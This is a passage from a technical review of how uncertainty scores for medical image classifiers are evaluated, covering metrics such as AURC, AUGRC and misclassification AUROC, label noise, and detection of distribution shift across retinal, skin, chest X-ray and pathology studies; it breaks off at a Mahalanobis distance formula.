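Under the definition that Oh and colleagues cite, the ratio and AUROC can each be calculated from the other, so any bias from the model's accuracy must affect both. This undercuts their argument for preferring the ratio in digital pathology, because they regard only AUROC as having that bias.

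The equivalence no longer holds when researchers change the calculation. *ReDAct* (2026), which studies agents built from language models, tracks the average quality of the cases kept and stops at 50% rejection. Calculated this way, the score for the ten cases would be about 0.47. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Measures for Ordinal Classification through Binary Reduction* (2025) points out that the ratio also requires a choice of performance measure. With the five retinopathy grades, for example, an evaluator could count a mistake of three grades as three times as bad as a mistake of one. Ratios from different papers are therefore comparable only if the calculations match.

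### Why calibration measures neither job

The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error. The evaluator sorts predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of cases.

Bernhardt and colleagues use a simulation to show that calibration error is a poor guide to misclassification detection. They drew 10,000 numbers x evenly between 0 and 1, and made each prediction right with probability x. Model 1's confidence was x, so it was well calibrated. Model 2 made the same predictions with confidence 0.9 + 0.1x, which was never below 90% although half of the predictions were wrong. The calibration errors were 0.02 for Model 1 and 0.45 for Model 2. Both models had a misclassification AUROC of 0.82, because the second formula narrows the range of confidences without changing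 their order. A hospital could refer the same patients with either model by setting a different threshold.

Recalibrating a two-class model doesn't help it find errors. Temperature scaling, a common recalibration method, divides all raw scores by one constant. With two classes and a cut-off of 0.5, this never changes how cases rank by confidence. With more classes it can reorder some cases, because the constant affects a prediction with one strong competing class differently from one with many weak ones.

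Calibration is even less useful for measuring shift detection, because its calculation doesn't include where an image came from. A model could be perfectly calibrated at two hospitals and have the same distribution of confidence at both, so that confidence couldn't be used to tell their images apart. Calibration still matters to a clinician who reads a confidence of 0.9 as a 90% probability that the prediction is correct.

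Some studies judge uncertainty by the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the outcomes, or by the negative log-likelihood. Traub and colleagues point out that both measures mix calibration with ranking, so a better score may come from better calibration or better ranking.

### Comparing a familiar with a shifted test set

To test whether uncertainty still flags misclassifications at a new hospital, an evaluator can compute a measure on the in-distribution test set and again on the shifted one. A change in AURC is ambiguous because AURC depends on the classifier's accuracy as well as on how well the uncertainty score ranks its errors. Bungert and colleagues report that the AURC of plain softmax confidence on chest X-rays rose from 15.3% on in-distribution images to 23.1% after acquisition shifts. The increase could mean that the classifier made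 more errors, that the score ranked them less well, or both.

AUGRC has the same ambiguity, which can be large. Jaeger and colleagues tested a softmax classifier on familiar microscope images of lymph nodes and found an accuracy of 94% and a misclassification AUROC of 0.89. In the same benchmark, Traub and colleagues report an AUGRC of 0.008 for familiar images and 0.091 for shifted ones. By the AUGRC formula, the second figure would fit either 64% accuracy with an AUROC still at 0.89, or 82% accuracy with an AUROC of 0.5, which means uncertainty is no better than chance at flagging errors. Determining which is closer to the actual result requires the accuracy or the AUROC on the shifted images.

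Class balance can change the results even if the model treats each class of patient the same way. Suppose a retinal classifier correctly identifies 70% of referable cases and 95% of non-referable ones. If 19% of photographs are referable, as in EyePACS, it misclassifies about 10% of all photographs. If 41% are referable, as in APTOS, it misclassifies about 15%, and both AURC and AUGRC get worse. Missed disease also rises from 58% to 81% of all errors. If the model is more confident when it misses disease than when it raises a false alarm, the misclassification AUROC falls as well.

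AUROC doesn't directly depend on how many errors a classifier makes, but the usefulness of a flag does. Suppose a threshold catches 80% of errors and also flags 20% of correct predictions. If 20 of 1,000 predictions are wrong, it produces 212 flags, of which 16 are for real errors. If 200 are wrong, it produces 320 flags, and half are for real errors. Malinin and colleagues warn that AUROC can give too favourable an impression when positives (here, errors) are rare.

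The common alternative, the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR), has the opposite problem. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are positives, and recall is another name for the true positive rate. A random ranking has an AUPR equal to the share of positives. When the positives are misclassifications, a classifier can therefore raise its AUPR by making more errors. In the CIFAR-10 experiments of Malinin and colleagues, single networks had an error rate of 8.0% and an AUPR of 48.2%, compared with 6.2% and 43.9% for an ensemble. The single networks were better at detecting their own errors as measured by AUPR, but the ensemble had the higher rejection ratio, at 86.8% against 84.6%.

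A significance test is another poor guide, because a tiny p value can accompany a separation too weak to use. Suppose the uncertainty scores of 10,000 familiar and 10,000 shifted images give an AUROC of 0.53. The Mann–Whitney test, the standard test for such a comparison, gives a p value below one in a trillion. Yet if both sets of scores follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that flags 5% of the familiar images would flag only about 6% of the shifted ones. A small p value is evidence that some difference exists, and with enough images almost any difference will produce one. The p value can also overstate the evidence when images are not independent. The lung data of Bungert and colleagues contain five neighbouring slices from each nodule, which a test that assumes independence would count as five separate observations.

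Significance tests that compare methods can also mislead. Traub and colleagues resampled their test images 500 times and ranked the 13 scores on each resample. In a few cases, a score had a worse average rank than its neighbour even though a test found its ranks significantly better, which can happen when one score's rank varies more than the other's. The analyst also chooses the number of resamples, and increasing it can lower the p value even when no new images are added.

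Tuning a method on shifted data can make it look better at detecting shift than it is. Malinin and colleagues trained a network on TinyImageNet, a set of everyday photographs, and used CIFAR-10 as an example of foreign data during training. The network's AUROC for shift detection was 100% when the shifted test set was CIFAR-100, which is closely related to CIFAR-10. On LSUN, a set of scenes, it was 64%, below the 68% of ordinary networks trained without foreign data. The tuned network had apparently learned to recognise the CIFAR collections, so testing it only on CIFAR-100 would have overstated its ability to detect other shifts.

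Choosing the best of several scores after seeing the shifted results has a similar effect. In Bungert and colleagues' skin lesion tests, one method beat all the others when the new site was a New York cancer centre, but not when it was a Barcelona hospital. A developer who had tuned on the New York images would have picked that method for Barcelona. It is safer to choose the method and its settings on familiar validation images, or on one new site, and then test on sites not used in making the choice.

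The number format can also distort a comparison. Computers round very high softmax probabilities to exactly 1, so confident predictions that should be ranked differently become tied. Jaeger and colleagues found that a vision transformer's AUROC for detecting misclassifications on lymph-node images was 0.89 with 16-bit numbers and 0.96 with 32-bit numbers. The effect is largest for accurate, confident classifiers, so the plain softmax baseline can look worse than it is. Jaeger and colleagues recommend 64-bit numbers for ranking.

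### Judging the classifier and the score together or apart

The main dispute over evaluation is whether to rate an uncertainty score by itself or together with the classifier. Jaeger and colleagues argue for rating them together because their goal is to prevent silent failures, which a developer can do by either avoiding errors or detecting them. They also argue that many uncertainty methods change the classifier's predictions, so each method has a different set of errors to detect. A method that makes the classifier worse may add errors that are easy to detect, which would raise its AUROC.

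Suppose one classifier makes 100 errors on 1,000 photographs, with a misclassification AUROC of 0.80. A second makes the same errors plus 100 more, nearly all on predictions it marks as very uncertain, and its AUROC is 0.89. The second looks better by AUROC, but its AUGRC (lower is better) is 0.038 against 0.023 for the first, so patients would suffer more silent failures.

Their experiments with ConfidNet, a second network that learns to predict the probability the classifier gives to the true class, had a similar result. On CIFAR-100, ConfidNet had the higher AUROC, but Monte Carlo dropout made the classifier more accurate and had the better AURC (0.067 against 0.073, where lower is better). Jaeger and colleagues therefore recommended AURC as the main measure. Several of them later helped develop its replacement, AUGRC, and this also favours dropout here (0.053 against 0.058, where lower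 is again better).

Bernhardt and colleagues take the opposite view and rely on AUROC and the false positive rate. An ensemble is usually more accurate than a single network, so its risk-coverage curve will usually be lower even if it is no better at detecting its own errors. A reader could then credit the uncertainty score with an improvement that came from more accurate diagnoses. To keep the errors as similar as they can, Bernhardt and colleagues use the same architecture for all scores where possible and train every model with dropout, even those that don't use it to estimate uncertainty. This reduces the problem that Jaeger and colleagues describe but can't remove it, because averaging several predictions still changes some diagnoses.

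A classifier can also score well on one measure and still be too inaccurate to use. Oh and colleagues note that a model with almost no accuracy can have a high rejection ratio, so they report accuracy alongside the ratio.

A hospital choosing between complete systems should compare them on a joint measure of accuracy and error detection, such as AUGRC, because every silent failure affects its patients. An evaluator who wants to know whether uncertainty still identifies errors after a shift needs a separate measure, misclassification AUROC, because the joint measure also changes when accuracy falls. Papers can meet both needs by reporting accuracy and misclassification AUROC for each test set. When predictions are scored only as right or wrong, readers can calculate AUGRC from those two numbers, but they can't recover the two numbers from AUGRC alone.

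## On familiar data, does uncertainty separate wrong from right diagnoses?

On most familiar test sets, uncertainty separates wrong diagnoses from right ones much better than chance, but many errors still have low uncertainty. More complex uncertainty scores have rarely done better than the maximum softmax probability.

### Retinopathy in 2017

Leibig, Allken and colleagues (2017) ran an early large test in *Leveraging uncertainty information from deep neural networks for disease detection*. They trained a network on 35,126 retinal photographs from the EyePACS collection and tested it on 53,576 others. They measured uncertainty as the standard deviation of the probabilities produced by Monte Carlo dropout, with dropout throughout the network. The entropy of the averaged prediction worked about as well.

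In the harder of the two tasks, detecting any retinopathy at all, the network was right on about 87% of photographs. Referring the most uncertain fifth raised accuracy on the rest to at least 90%. Out of 100 photographs, the network would make about 13 errors, with at most 8 among the 80 not referred, so referral caught at least about two fifths of the errors.

They also measured the diagnostic AUROC on the photographs that remained after referral.

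| Task and network | None referred | 10% referred | 20% referred | 30% referred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grade 1 or worse, their own network | 0.889 | 0.898 | 0.908 | 0.918 |
| Grade 2 or worse, their own network | 0.927 | 0.938 | 0.947 | 0.956 |
| Grade 2 or worse, a network from a public competition | 0.947 | 0.953 | 0.954 | 0.956 |

The competition network started out better but gained less from referral, so the two networks performed equally well once 30% of photographs had gone to a human. The competition network had dropout only in its last layers, which may have made its uncertainty less informative.

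When Leibig and colleagues switched dropout off and referred cases by the entropy of the single softmax prediction, performance improved less than with dropout on. For detecting any retinopathy, this was worse than random referral until they referred about 30% of cases. They blame miscalibration and conclude that a Bayesian method is necessary. Miscalibration can explain the result only if the probabilities lean towards one class, so that truly borderline photographs do not get probabilities near 0.5. If the network had merely overstated its confidence in both classes, the order of referral would have stayed the same.

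### Nine scores on six datasets

In *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification*, Bernhardt and colleagues tested whether such an advantage holds more widely. They compared softmax confidence, Monte Carlo dropout, the Laplace approximation, SWAG, deep ensembles, ConfidNet, DOCTOR, TrustScore and DUQ. DOCTOR uses the squares of all the class probabilities. TrustScore compares an image's distance from the nearest training image of the predicted class with its distance from the nearest one of any other class. DUQ replaces the softmax with distances to a central point for each class.

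Three of the datasets contain images, 28 pixels wide, of abdominal organs, colon tissue and kidney cells. The others are breast ultrasound scans, chest X-rays with or without signs of pneumonia, and the EyePACS photographs. The colon training and test sets come from different clinical centres, so the colon test images are not strictly familiar. For each dataset, Bernhardt and colleagues used one architecture and the same dropout training for all scores where they could. They repeated the training five times and built each ensemble from three of the five networks.

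The misclassification AUROC was above 0.75 on every dataset. But when the threshold was set to send 20% of correct predictions to a human, the system still accepted a very high share of the errors on most datasets. No method consistently beat softmax. The same was true with two other architectures, although that check left out SWAG, ConfidNet and DUQ because training them took too many resources.

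Ensembles improved the diagnoses on all six datasets. On the kidney cells, for example, accuracy rose from 66.3% to 68.2%. But ensembles did not consistently improve how well uncertainty ranked the remaining errors. TrustScore did well on some datasets but badly on kidney cells and pneumonia, where the classes overlapped more in feature space. DUQ was hard to train on the retinal photographs and reached a diagnostic AUROC of only 0.730, compared with 0.899 for the ordinary network.

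The benchmark could miss a small advantage for ensembles, since the breast ultrasound test set has only about 156 images. Ensembles of more than three networks might also do better. Even so, a hospital would have little reason to run several networks just to find errors, though it might well run them for the better diagnoses.

Bungert and colleagues found one possible exception. They combined Monte Carlo dropout with a training method that lets the network assign probability to an extra "abstain" answer, and this combination had the best AURC on familiar data in three of their four tasks. On lung nodules it was 4.0%, compared with 6.7% for plain softmax. The training method also changes the classifier, so the better AURC could mean fewer errors or errors that are easier to find. On the fourth task, skin lesions, the results with and without dropout are identical to three digits in every test,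 which suggests that dropout had no effect on that network.

### Newer work on skin, chest and eye images

The closest recent counterpart to the 2022 benchmark is a study of skin lesions. In *Uncertainty Identifies Difficult Samples Across Methods*, Koole, Guo and Valdenegro-Toro (2026) pooled images from 18 sources and tested five methods and a softmax baseline on 5,920 of them. DropConnect works like Monte Carlo dropout but switches off individual weights instead of units. The table gives results for telling malignant from non-malignant lesions, except in the last column, which shows the misclassification AUROC when the same networks chose among five diagnoses.

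| Method | Accuracy, two classes | Misclassification AUROC, two classes | Misclassification AUROC, five classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.911 | 0.881 | 0.868 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.926 | 0.889 | 0.884 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.927 | 0.877 | 0.877 |
| DropConnect | 0.927 | 0.885 | 0.878 |
| DUQ | 0.909 | 0.879 | 0.846 |
| Flipout | 0.868 | 0.842 | 0.833 |

With two classes, the ensemble beats softmax at finding errors by 0.008. Putting the figures into the AUGRC formula gives 0.0136 for softmax and 0.0103 for the ensemble. Roughly four fifths of that improvement comes from the ensemble's higher accuracy.

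Referring the fifth of images on which the ensemble was most uncertain still reduced the error rate on the rest from 7.4% to 2.5%. That means the 1,184 referrals caught about 320 of the 438 errors, or nearly three quarters, compared with roughly two fifths in the retinopathy study. The result applies mainly to light skin, because the test set has effectively no malignant lesions on the darkest skin type and between three and six on each of the next two darkest.

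Separating wrong from right diagnoses is harder on chest X-rays. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained two networks to report findings such as fluid around the lungs. At the training hospital, about 65% of the findings they reported were wrong. The distance between a network's raw score and its threshold separated wrong from right reports with an AUROC of only 0.646 and 0.660 for the two networks.

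These figures cover only positive reports, while most others in this section mix positive and negative predictions. A model can get a good AUROC on mixed predictions largely by being confident about clearly healthy patients, which doesn't help a radiologist decide whether a reported finding is real. Chapagai and colleagues also tried saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that influenced the prediction. At the training hospital, adding a measure of how much the map concentrated on the chest raised the AUROC by at most about 0.002.

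In *SpatialUQ*, Mahbub, Biswas and colleagues (2026) report a more favourable result on X-rays from the same public collection. Their score compares the network's prediction for the whole X-ray with its average prediction for five crops, on the assumption that a reliable prediction should change little between them. The score detected failures with an AUROC of 0.784, against 0.664 for Monte Carlo dropout. They referred the 4.3% of images with the highest scores, and 58.7% of these were failures.

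A failure here is any image whose Brier score is in the worst quarter of the test set, not a wrong diagnosis, so 25% of randomly referred images would be failures on average. Referring 4.3% of the images caught 10% of the failures, and referring 9.2% caught 20%.

Mahbub and colleagues compared their score with two simpler ones, confidence and entropy, which had AUROCs of 0.401 and 0.177 in this network. They describe both as close to chance, but 0.177 is far below the chance value of 0.5. Ranking the images by entropy in the opposite order would have given an AUROC of 0.823, higher than that of their own score. They attribute the low values to overconfidence caused by their training method, which included giving extra weight to rare findings.

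A combined score reached 0.832, compared with 0.813 for an ensemble of five. But the combined score learns its weights from labelled images, so it can learn to use entropy in reverse. Removing entropy lowered its result by 0.044, while removing the crop score lowered it by 0.005. With ordinary classifiers of everyday photographs, confidence alone reached at least 0.913 and the crop score at most 0.717.

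How well the crop score works also depends on the disease. Its AUROC was 0.979 for pneumonia, which tends to affect a large area, and 0.368 for nodules. A nodule may lie in only one or two crops, so the crop predictions can differ from the whole-image prediction even when the diagnosis is right.

In Xu and Fan (2026), *CUPID*, the best score for finding errors varied between datasets. CUPID adds a small network to a trained classifier and produces two uncertainty scores. The aleatoric score is the network's prediction of the squared difference between the classifier's output and the label. For the epistemic score, the network learns to alter the features as much as possible while keeping the prediction the same, and the score is how much the prediction still changes. The aleatoric score was better at finding errors in glaucoma detection, with an AUROC of 0.870 against 0.769 for the epistemic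 score. On skin lesions, the epistemic score was better, with 0.855 against 0.769.

Xu and Fan infer that uncertainty comes mainly from noise in the data for glaucoma and from the model's lack of knowledge for skin lesions. The inference is shaky because the aleatoric branch learns directly from the classifier's mistakes, much as ConfidNet does, and could pick up any mistake with a recognisable pattern. A hospital would also need its own labelled images to know which score to use. The wrong one would do no better than Monte Carlo dropout on glaucoma (0.768) and clearly worse on skin lesions (0.829). The comparison omits plain softmax, the simplest score, so it does not show whether either score beats it.

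The newer scores therefore haven't overturned the 2022 result. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about the wider literature, and treats scores from a single prediction as the baseline that scores based on altered images must beat. Softmax confidence can fail badly when training has distorted the probabilities, as in the chest X-ray network above, so a developer should check it on labelled images before relying on it.

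### Borderline images and misleading images

All these scores have trouble flagging errors on images that look typical of the wrong class. Uncertainty is high near a class boundary, where many errors occur, but these images lie far from the boundary on the wrong side. The classifier is confident about them for the same reason it is confident about its correct predictions.

In Leibig and colleagues' work on retinopathy, the grades on either side of the diagnostic boundary dominated the most uncertain photographs. These were grades 0 and 1 when the boundary lay between them, and grades 1 and 2 when it was moved there. Uncertainty was also higher for patients with one eye labelled healthy and the other diseased, although the network processed one eye at a time. At one threshold, these patients accounted for nearly 20% of the referred photographs but only about 8% of the others.

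Missed findings on chest X-rays are often near misses of this kind. In one of the two networks Chapagai and colleagues studied, images with missed findings contained stronger evidence of disease than images correctly classified as negative, but not enough to cross the threshold. Distance to the threshold therefore identified missed findings better than false positives.

The best evidence on the misleading images comes from the skin lesions. For each method, Koole and colleagues counted how many of the other four had misclassified an image. Average entropy rose with that number but dropped when all four were wrong, and overconfidence was highest for those images. Switching methods doesn't solve this because they rank the images so similarly by entropy. The rank correlation between the entropies of DUQ and the ensemble was 0.91 with two classes, and even the least similar pair reached 0.54.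 All the methods used the same training images and basic architecture, so they could all learn the same misleading association.

One such association may be between non-malignant diagnoses and the measuring marks that clinicians place beside a lesion. Almost all the non-malignant images with very low entropy had a mark. Clinicians measure a lesion because it seems worth watching, so a network that treats the mark as a sign that the lesion is harmless could confidently miss a cancer. Koole and colleagues noticed this pattern by looking at the images and did not measure its effect.

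When Bungert and colleagues tested classifiers on skin lesions from a new cancer centre, most silent failures lay near the boundary, where the confidence score should have been low. Distance from the boundary therefore does not explain every silent failure. Even borderline errors can go unflagged if the network is overconfident there.

When grades are ordered, uncertainty can fail to separate wrong from right diagnoses in the middle grades. Brenzikofer, Monzon and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification of Central Canal Stenosis Deep Learning Classifier*, graded narrowing of the spinal canal on MRI scans as normal/mild, moderate or severe. Misclassified discs had significantly higher entropy than correctly classified ones when the true grade was normal/mild or severe. For moderate discs, neither Monte Carlo dropout nor test-time augmentation showed a significant difference. The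 moderate grade borders both others, so the network's uncertainty may be high even when its classification is correct.

The small number of moderate discs is probably not the whole reason. The test set had 108, and the network got about 31 wrong, but the difference was significant for the severe discs with only about 14 errors. Most errors, about 152 of 197, were on normal or mild discs, where entropy did help. Brenzikofer and colleagues also measured uncertainty as the spread in the probability of the true grade, but a hospital can't use that measure because it doesn't know the true grade when it needs the warning.

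### When the reference label is wrong or disputed

Studies count a prediction as wrong when it differs from the reference label, but the label may itself be wrong. *Adaptive Label Error Detection* (2026) cites day-to-day error rates of 3–5% for radiologists, and disagreement between observers of nearly 25% on some tasks. *On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images* (2026) distinguishes mislabelled images, which have a correct answer that someone failed to record, from disagreement, which often reflects real ambiguity.

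Ambiguity limits even a perfect model. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, list it among the reasons why referral falls short of a perfect ranking. With two classes, let η be the probability that an image's label is "referable". The best possible classifier is then still wrong with probability

1 − max(η, 1 − η)

If experts split evenly between two diagnoses for a photograph, the lowest possible chance of error on it is 0.5. The average of this minimum over the cases the model keeps is the lowest error rate any classifier could have on them. An uncertainty score can lower that rate only if it is used to refer the ambiguous cases.

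Suppose experts split evenly on 100 of 1,000 photographs, and each label records one expert's opinion. A model that is right on the other 900 and most uncertain about these 100 would have a misclassification AUROC of about 0.97. If the hospital referred those 100 for review, about half would count as false alarms, even though all of them deserve a second opinion.

Mislabelled images do more damage to the AUROC. Suppose a model is truly wrong on 100 of 1,000 images and ranks exactly those as the most uncertain, giving a perfect AUROC of 1. If 3% of the labels are wrong at random, about 27 confident and correct diagnoses count as errors, and the measured AUROC falls to 0.89. With 5% wrong, it falls to 0.84. Several of the better results above are in this range, so some of their apparent silent failures may be correct diagnoses. In practice, many label errors are probably on difficult images,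 where the model is uncertain anyway, and these lower the AUROC less.

The problem is likely to be serious for the two chest X-ray studies, because a program extracted that collection's labels from written reports. Chapagai and colleagues' networks separated diseased from healthy images better at two hospitals in Hanoi than at the hospital that supplied the training data. Five radiologists had agreed on the Hanoi labels, so cleaner labels could plausibly explain the difference, although the patients and X-ray views also differed.

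An evaluator can ask experts to recheck the most confident errors. Leibig and colleagues suggest using these errors to find wrong labels, since an easy image with a wrong label should produce a confident error. Bungert and colleagues found a possible example, a skin lesion labelled malignant that the classifier placed deep among the benign ones. It could be a rare subtype or a mislabelled image. Experts will not always be able to tell whether a label is wrong. In *CleanPatrick* (2025), three experts judged which of 400 dermatology images had wrong labels, and their agreement was 0.42 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.667 is the usual minimum for reliable data.

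## Does uncertainty rise when the images come from somewhere else?

Separately trained networks should disagree more as images differ more from the training data, if those data are what make them agree. In tests, uncertainty can rise sharply when the shift is large, such as a different type of image. The rise is usually modest when the images come from another scanner or show a disease absent from the training data, and uncertainty on some shifted images is lower than on images like those used in training.

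### Why confidence can grow with distance

Many image classifiers are built from ReLU units, which pass positive numbers on and replace negative ones with zero. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that such networks become almost certain of one class far from the data. For any given input, each unit is either on (passing its number on) or off (giving zero). The whole network is one linear formula as long as no unit switches, so the space of inputs splits into a finite number of regions, each with its own formula.

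Suppose we multiply an input x by a growing number α, which moves it away from the origin in a straight line. The regions are convex, so a straight line that leaves one can't come back to it. Because their number is finite, the line must eventually stay in a single region. There, the raw score of class k is

z_k(αx) = α(v_k · x) + a_k

where v_k and a_k are constants for that region. The gaps between the class scores grow in proportion to α, and the probability of the class whose score rises fastest approaches 1. With two classes and a gap of 2, the probability is 0.88. If the gap grows fivefold to 10, the probability is 0.99995, although the input contains no new evidence about the diagnosis. The proof needs only the weak condition that no two classes have the same v_k. Temperature scaling can't prevent the effect, because dividing all the scores by a constant only delays it.

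Ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout have a related problem because their uncertainty estimates can level off as an input becomes more extreme. In *Know Your Limits*, Ulmer and Cinà (2020) showed that as one input value grows without limit, maximum softmax probability, variance, predictive entropy and mutual information all approach fixed levels, provided that every class score keeps responding to that value.

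The fixed level of uncertainty can be high. Suppose each of five networks assigns one class a probability of 1. If all five predict "referable", predictive entropy and mutual information are both 0. If three predict "referable" and two predict "non-referable", both are 0.97 bits, close to the maximum of 1. So whether an ensemble flags a distant image depends on whether its members predict different classes for it, which the theorem does not determine. In Ulmer and Cinà's simulated two-class problem, an ordinary ensemble had large areas of constant uncertainty, which were less apparent when training encouraged the members to differ.

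We can conclude little about a new scanner from either proof. Hein and colleagues point out that their theorem doesn't directly apply to images, because pixel values have a fixed range. A scan from another hospital is also not a familiar scan multiplied by a large number. The proofs show only that nothing in the design of these networks guarantees that uncertainty will rise. Hein and colleagues also prove that a design in which class scores depend on an input's distance from the training examples avoids the problem, because all classes then get nearly equal probabilities far from the data.

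### Features that the classifier discards

Besides sharing mistakes, the members of an ensemble can all be insensitive to whatever has changed. Training doesn't require a classifier to keep details that don't help with its task, and if the shift affects only those details, familiar and shifted images have almost the same features.

In *OpenMIBOOD*, Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues (2025) trained a network to name the instrument in frames from videos of gallbladder operations. In frames with a medium amount of smoke, the smoke was often in parts of the picture without an instrument, and a map of the pixels that influenced the prediction showed that the network relied mainly on the instrument. Gutbrod and colleagues expect that smoke would have affected the features more if the task had been to identify organs, because smoke can hide them.

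The last layer discards still more information. With three classes, the softmax probabilities depend on only two differences between raw scores, even if the layer below outputs 2,048 features. The features can therefore change without changing any of the probabilities, as long as those two differences stay the same.

### Graded corruption and unrelated images

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, measured uncertainty on images altered by increasing amounts. They rotated and moved handwritten digits, and applied 16 kinds of distortion at five strengths to everyday photographs. They also tested the networks on images from unrelated datasets. Ideally, uncertainty would rise as accuracy fell, and predictions on unrelated images would have high entropy.

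Accuracy fell and calibration worsened as the distortions became stronger. Ensembles of ten networks were the most accurate, and under strong distortion they were also the best calibrated. Five networks were enough for most of this benefit. A single network with twice as many filters did not show it, so the benefit did not come from size alone. Temperature scaling worked well on familiar images but much less well on distorted ones.

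Networks that handled distorted images well were not always uncertain about unrelated ones. Most of the networks trained on digits classified pictures of letters with high confidence. The main exception was a variational Bayesian network, which was the least accurate on familiar digits. Among networks trained on CIFAR-10, those with temperature scaling had the highest entropy on photographs of house numbers, although ensembles were better calibrated on distorted images.

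With medical signals, average uncertainty sometimes fell as the corruption grew. Xia, Han and Mascolo (2022), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification on Biosignal Classification Tasks under Dataset Shift*, corrupted sound recordings and heart traces at five strengths. In detecting COVID-19 from coughs, breathing and speech, accuracy fell as expected, but for most methods average entropy also fell, at every strength of one corruption and at the greatest strength of another. As random noise increased, most of the networks classified more recordings as negative, apparently because the noise pushed recordings towards that class instead of towards the decision boundary, where uncertainty is high.

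### Unfamiliar diseases

A new disease on a familiar type of scan is a harder test than a completely different type of image. *Few-shot out-of-distribution detection for automated screening in retinal OCT images* (Araújo, Aresta and colleagues, 2023) compared the two using optical coherence tomography (OCT) scans, which show cross-sections of the retina. The classifier sorted these scans into healthy retinas and three forms of age-related macular degeneration. It was then tested on 295 OCT scans showing three other retinal diseases and on 216 colour photographs of the retina. The table gives the AUROC for separating each group from 505 familiar scans.

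| Score | Unfamiliar diseases | Colour photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy, single network | 0.706 | 0.614 |
| Entropy, Monte Carlo dropout | 0.715 | 0.825 |
| Entropy, test-time augmentation | 0.714 | 0.976 |
| Entropy, ensemble of 20 | 0.717 | 0.991 |
| Mahalanobis distance, single network | 0.656 | 0.894 |
| Cosine distance, single network | 0.851 | 0.994 |

The ensemble did much better than the single network on colour photographs, but only 0.011 better on unfamiliar diseases. One of those diseases, Stargardt disease, looks much like the geographic atrophy the classifier had learned to recognise, so all 20 networks could plausibly make the same confident mistake. The results for colour photographs need some caution because those for the single network and dropout are averages over ten training runs, while those for the ensemble and test-time augmentation come from one run each.

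Results vary more on lymph node slides. In *Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection in Digital Pathology Using Multi-Head Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), Linmans, van der Laak and Litjens trained networks to tell normal lymph node tissue from breast cancer metastases, then tested them on lymphoma, which is neither. The AUROC for detecting lymphoma was 0.868 for a deep ensemble, 0.883 for Monte Carlo dropout, and 0.917 for a network with several output heads, which needs only one pass per image. According to *Benchmarking common uncertainty estimation methods with histopathological images under domain shift* (2023), Linmans and colleagues later looked for foreign tissue in breast and prostate slides. Araújo and colleagues report that the Linmans group, in its histopathology work, found plain softmax only slightly worse than the other methods.

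*Can you trust predictive uncertainty under real dataset shifts in digital pathology?* (Thagaard, Hauberg and colleagues, 2020) reported much weaker results for another unfamiliar cancer on the same kind of slide. The networks were trained to find metastases of adenocarcinoma, the usual type of breast cancer, then tested on squamous cell carcinoma that had spread from the head and neck. The AUROC for telling the new cancer from ordinary breast cancer slides was 0.641 for a single network, 0.598 for dropout and 0.732 for an ensemble of five. With the ensemble, a threshold that caught 95% of the new cancer would also have flagged 93% of the ordinary tissue. The ensemble's AUROC rose to 0.816 on the five slides where the new cancer looked least like the old one.

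The labels may explain part of the gap between the two studies. Lymphoma has no correct label when the only choices are normal tissue and breast cancer metastasis. Squamous cell carcinoma in a lymph node is still a metastasis, so "tumour" is correct. The networks correctly labelled between 87% and 90% of the tissue samples from these slides. Higher uncertainty would have alerted a pathologist to the new type of cancer, but it would also have sent many correct diagnoses for review.

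Mixup, which trains a network on blends of two images with correspondingly blended labels, did better on the new cancer, with an AUROC of 0.863. But it was less accurate on the familiar test set, at 86.5% compared with 90.5% for ordinary training. Thagaard and colleagues still warn against expecting current methods to flag new abnormalities.

*Accurate diagnosis of lymphoma on whole-slide histopathology images using deep learning* reports a more favourable result. Its Bayesian networks learned to distinguish follicular lymphoma from a benign enlargement of lymph node tissue, and their uncertainty flagged both other types of lymphoma and technically different slides from outside centres. This uncertainty score is useful as a general warning, but a pathologist could not tell from it alone whether a slide showed another disease or came from a laboratory that prepares slides differently.

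### Which class the networks disagree about

A possible refinement is to ask which diagnosis the predictions disagree about. *Not Just How Much, But Where* splits mutual information into approximate contributions from each class:

C_k = σ_k² / (2μ_k)

Here μ_k is the average probability of class k over the separate predictions, and σ_k² is the variance of that probability. The sum of C_k over all classes is roughly the mutual information, measured with natural logarithms. Dividing by μ_k gives more weight to disagreement about rare classes. If severe retinopathy has an average probability of 0.06 and another grade has 0.60, and both variances are 0.001, severe retinopathy contributes ten times as much (0.0083 against 0.0008).

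The paper tested whether a network trained on pictures of clothing could detect Japanese characters, and whether one trained on adult intensive care records could detect records of newborns. It did not test shift detection on medical images. For the clothing network, the AUROC was 0.665 for maximum softmax probability, 0.724 for mutual information and 0.735 for the sum of the class contributions. For the patient records, the corresponding values were 0.688, 0.802 and 0.815. Most of the improvement over maximum softmax probability therefore came from measuring disagreement between predictions, which mutual information already does. With a deep ensemble on the patient records, the sum had almost no advantage over mutual information (0.753 against 0.752).

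Using only the contribution of "death" made detection of newborn records worse, with an AUROC of 0.740. With two classes, the probabilities add up to 1, so their variances are equal and the two contributions differ only because the average probabilities differ. Splitting by class therefore adds no information about where the networks disagree. The split could be more informative with several diagnoses, but a hospital does not know in advance which class a new kind of image will affect.

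The patient records also show that a large rise in average uncertainty does not guarantee that a score can reliably identify unfamiliar patients. The unweighted variance averaged 1.71 times as high for newborns as for familiar patients, the largest increase of any score. But its AUROC was only 0.778, below that of mutual information, because the two groups' scores overlapped too much.

### Distance in feature space

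The main rival to output uncertainty measures how far an image's features lie from those of the training images. The best-known version uses the Mahalanobis distance, which takes account of how much each feature normally varies:

d(x) = min_c √((f − m_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − m_c))

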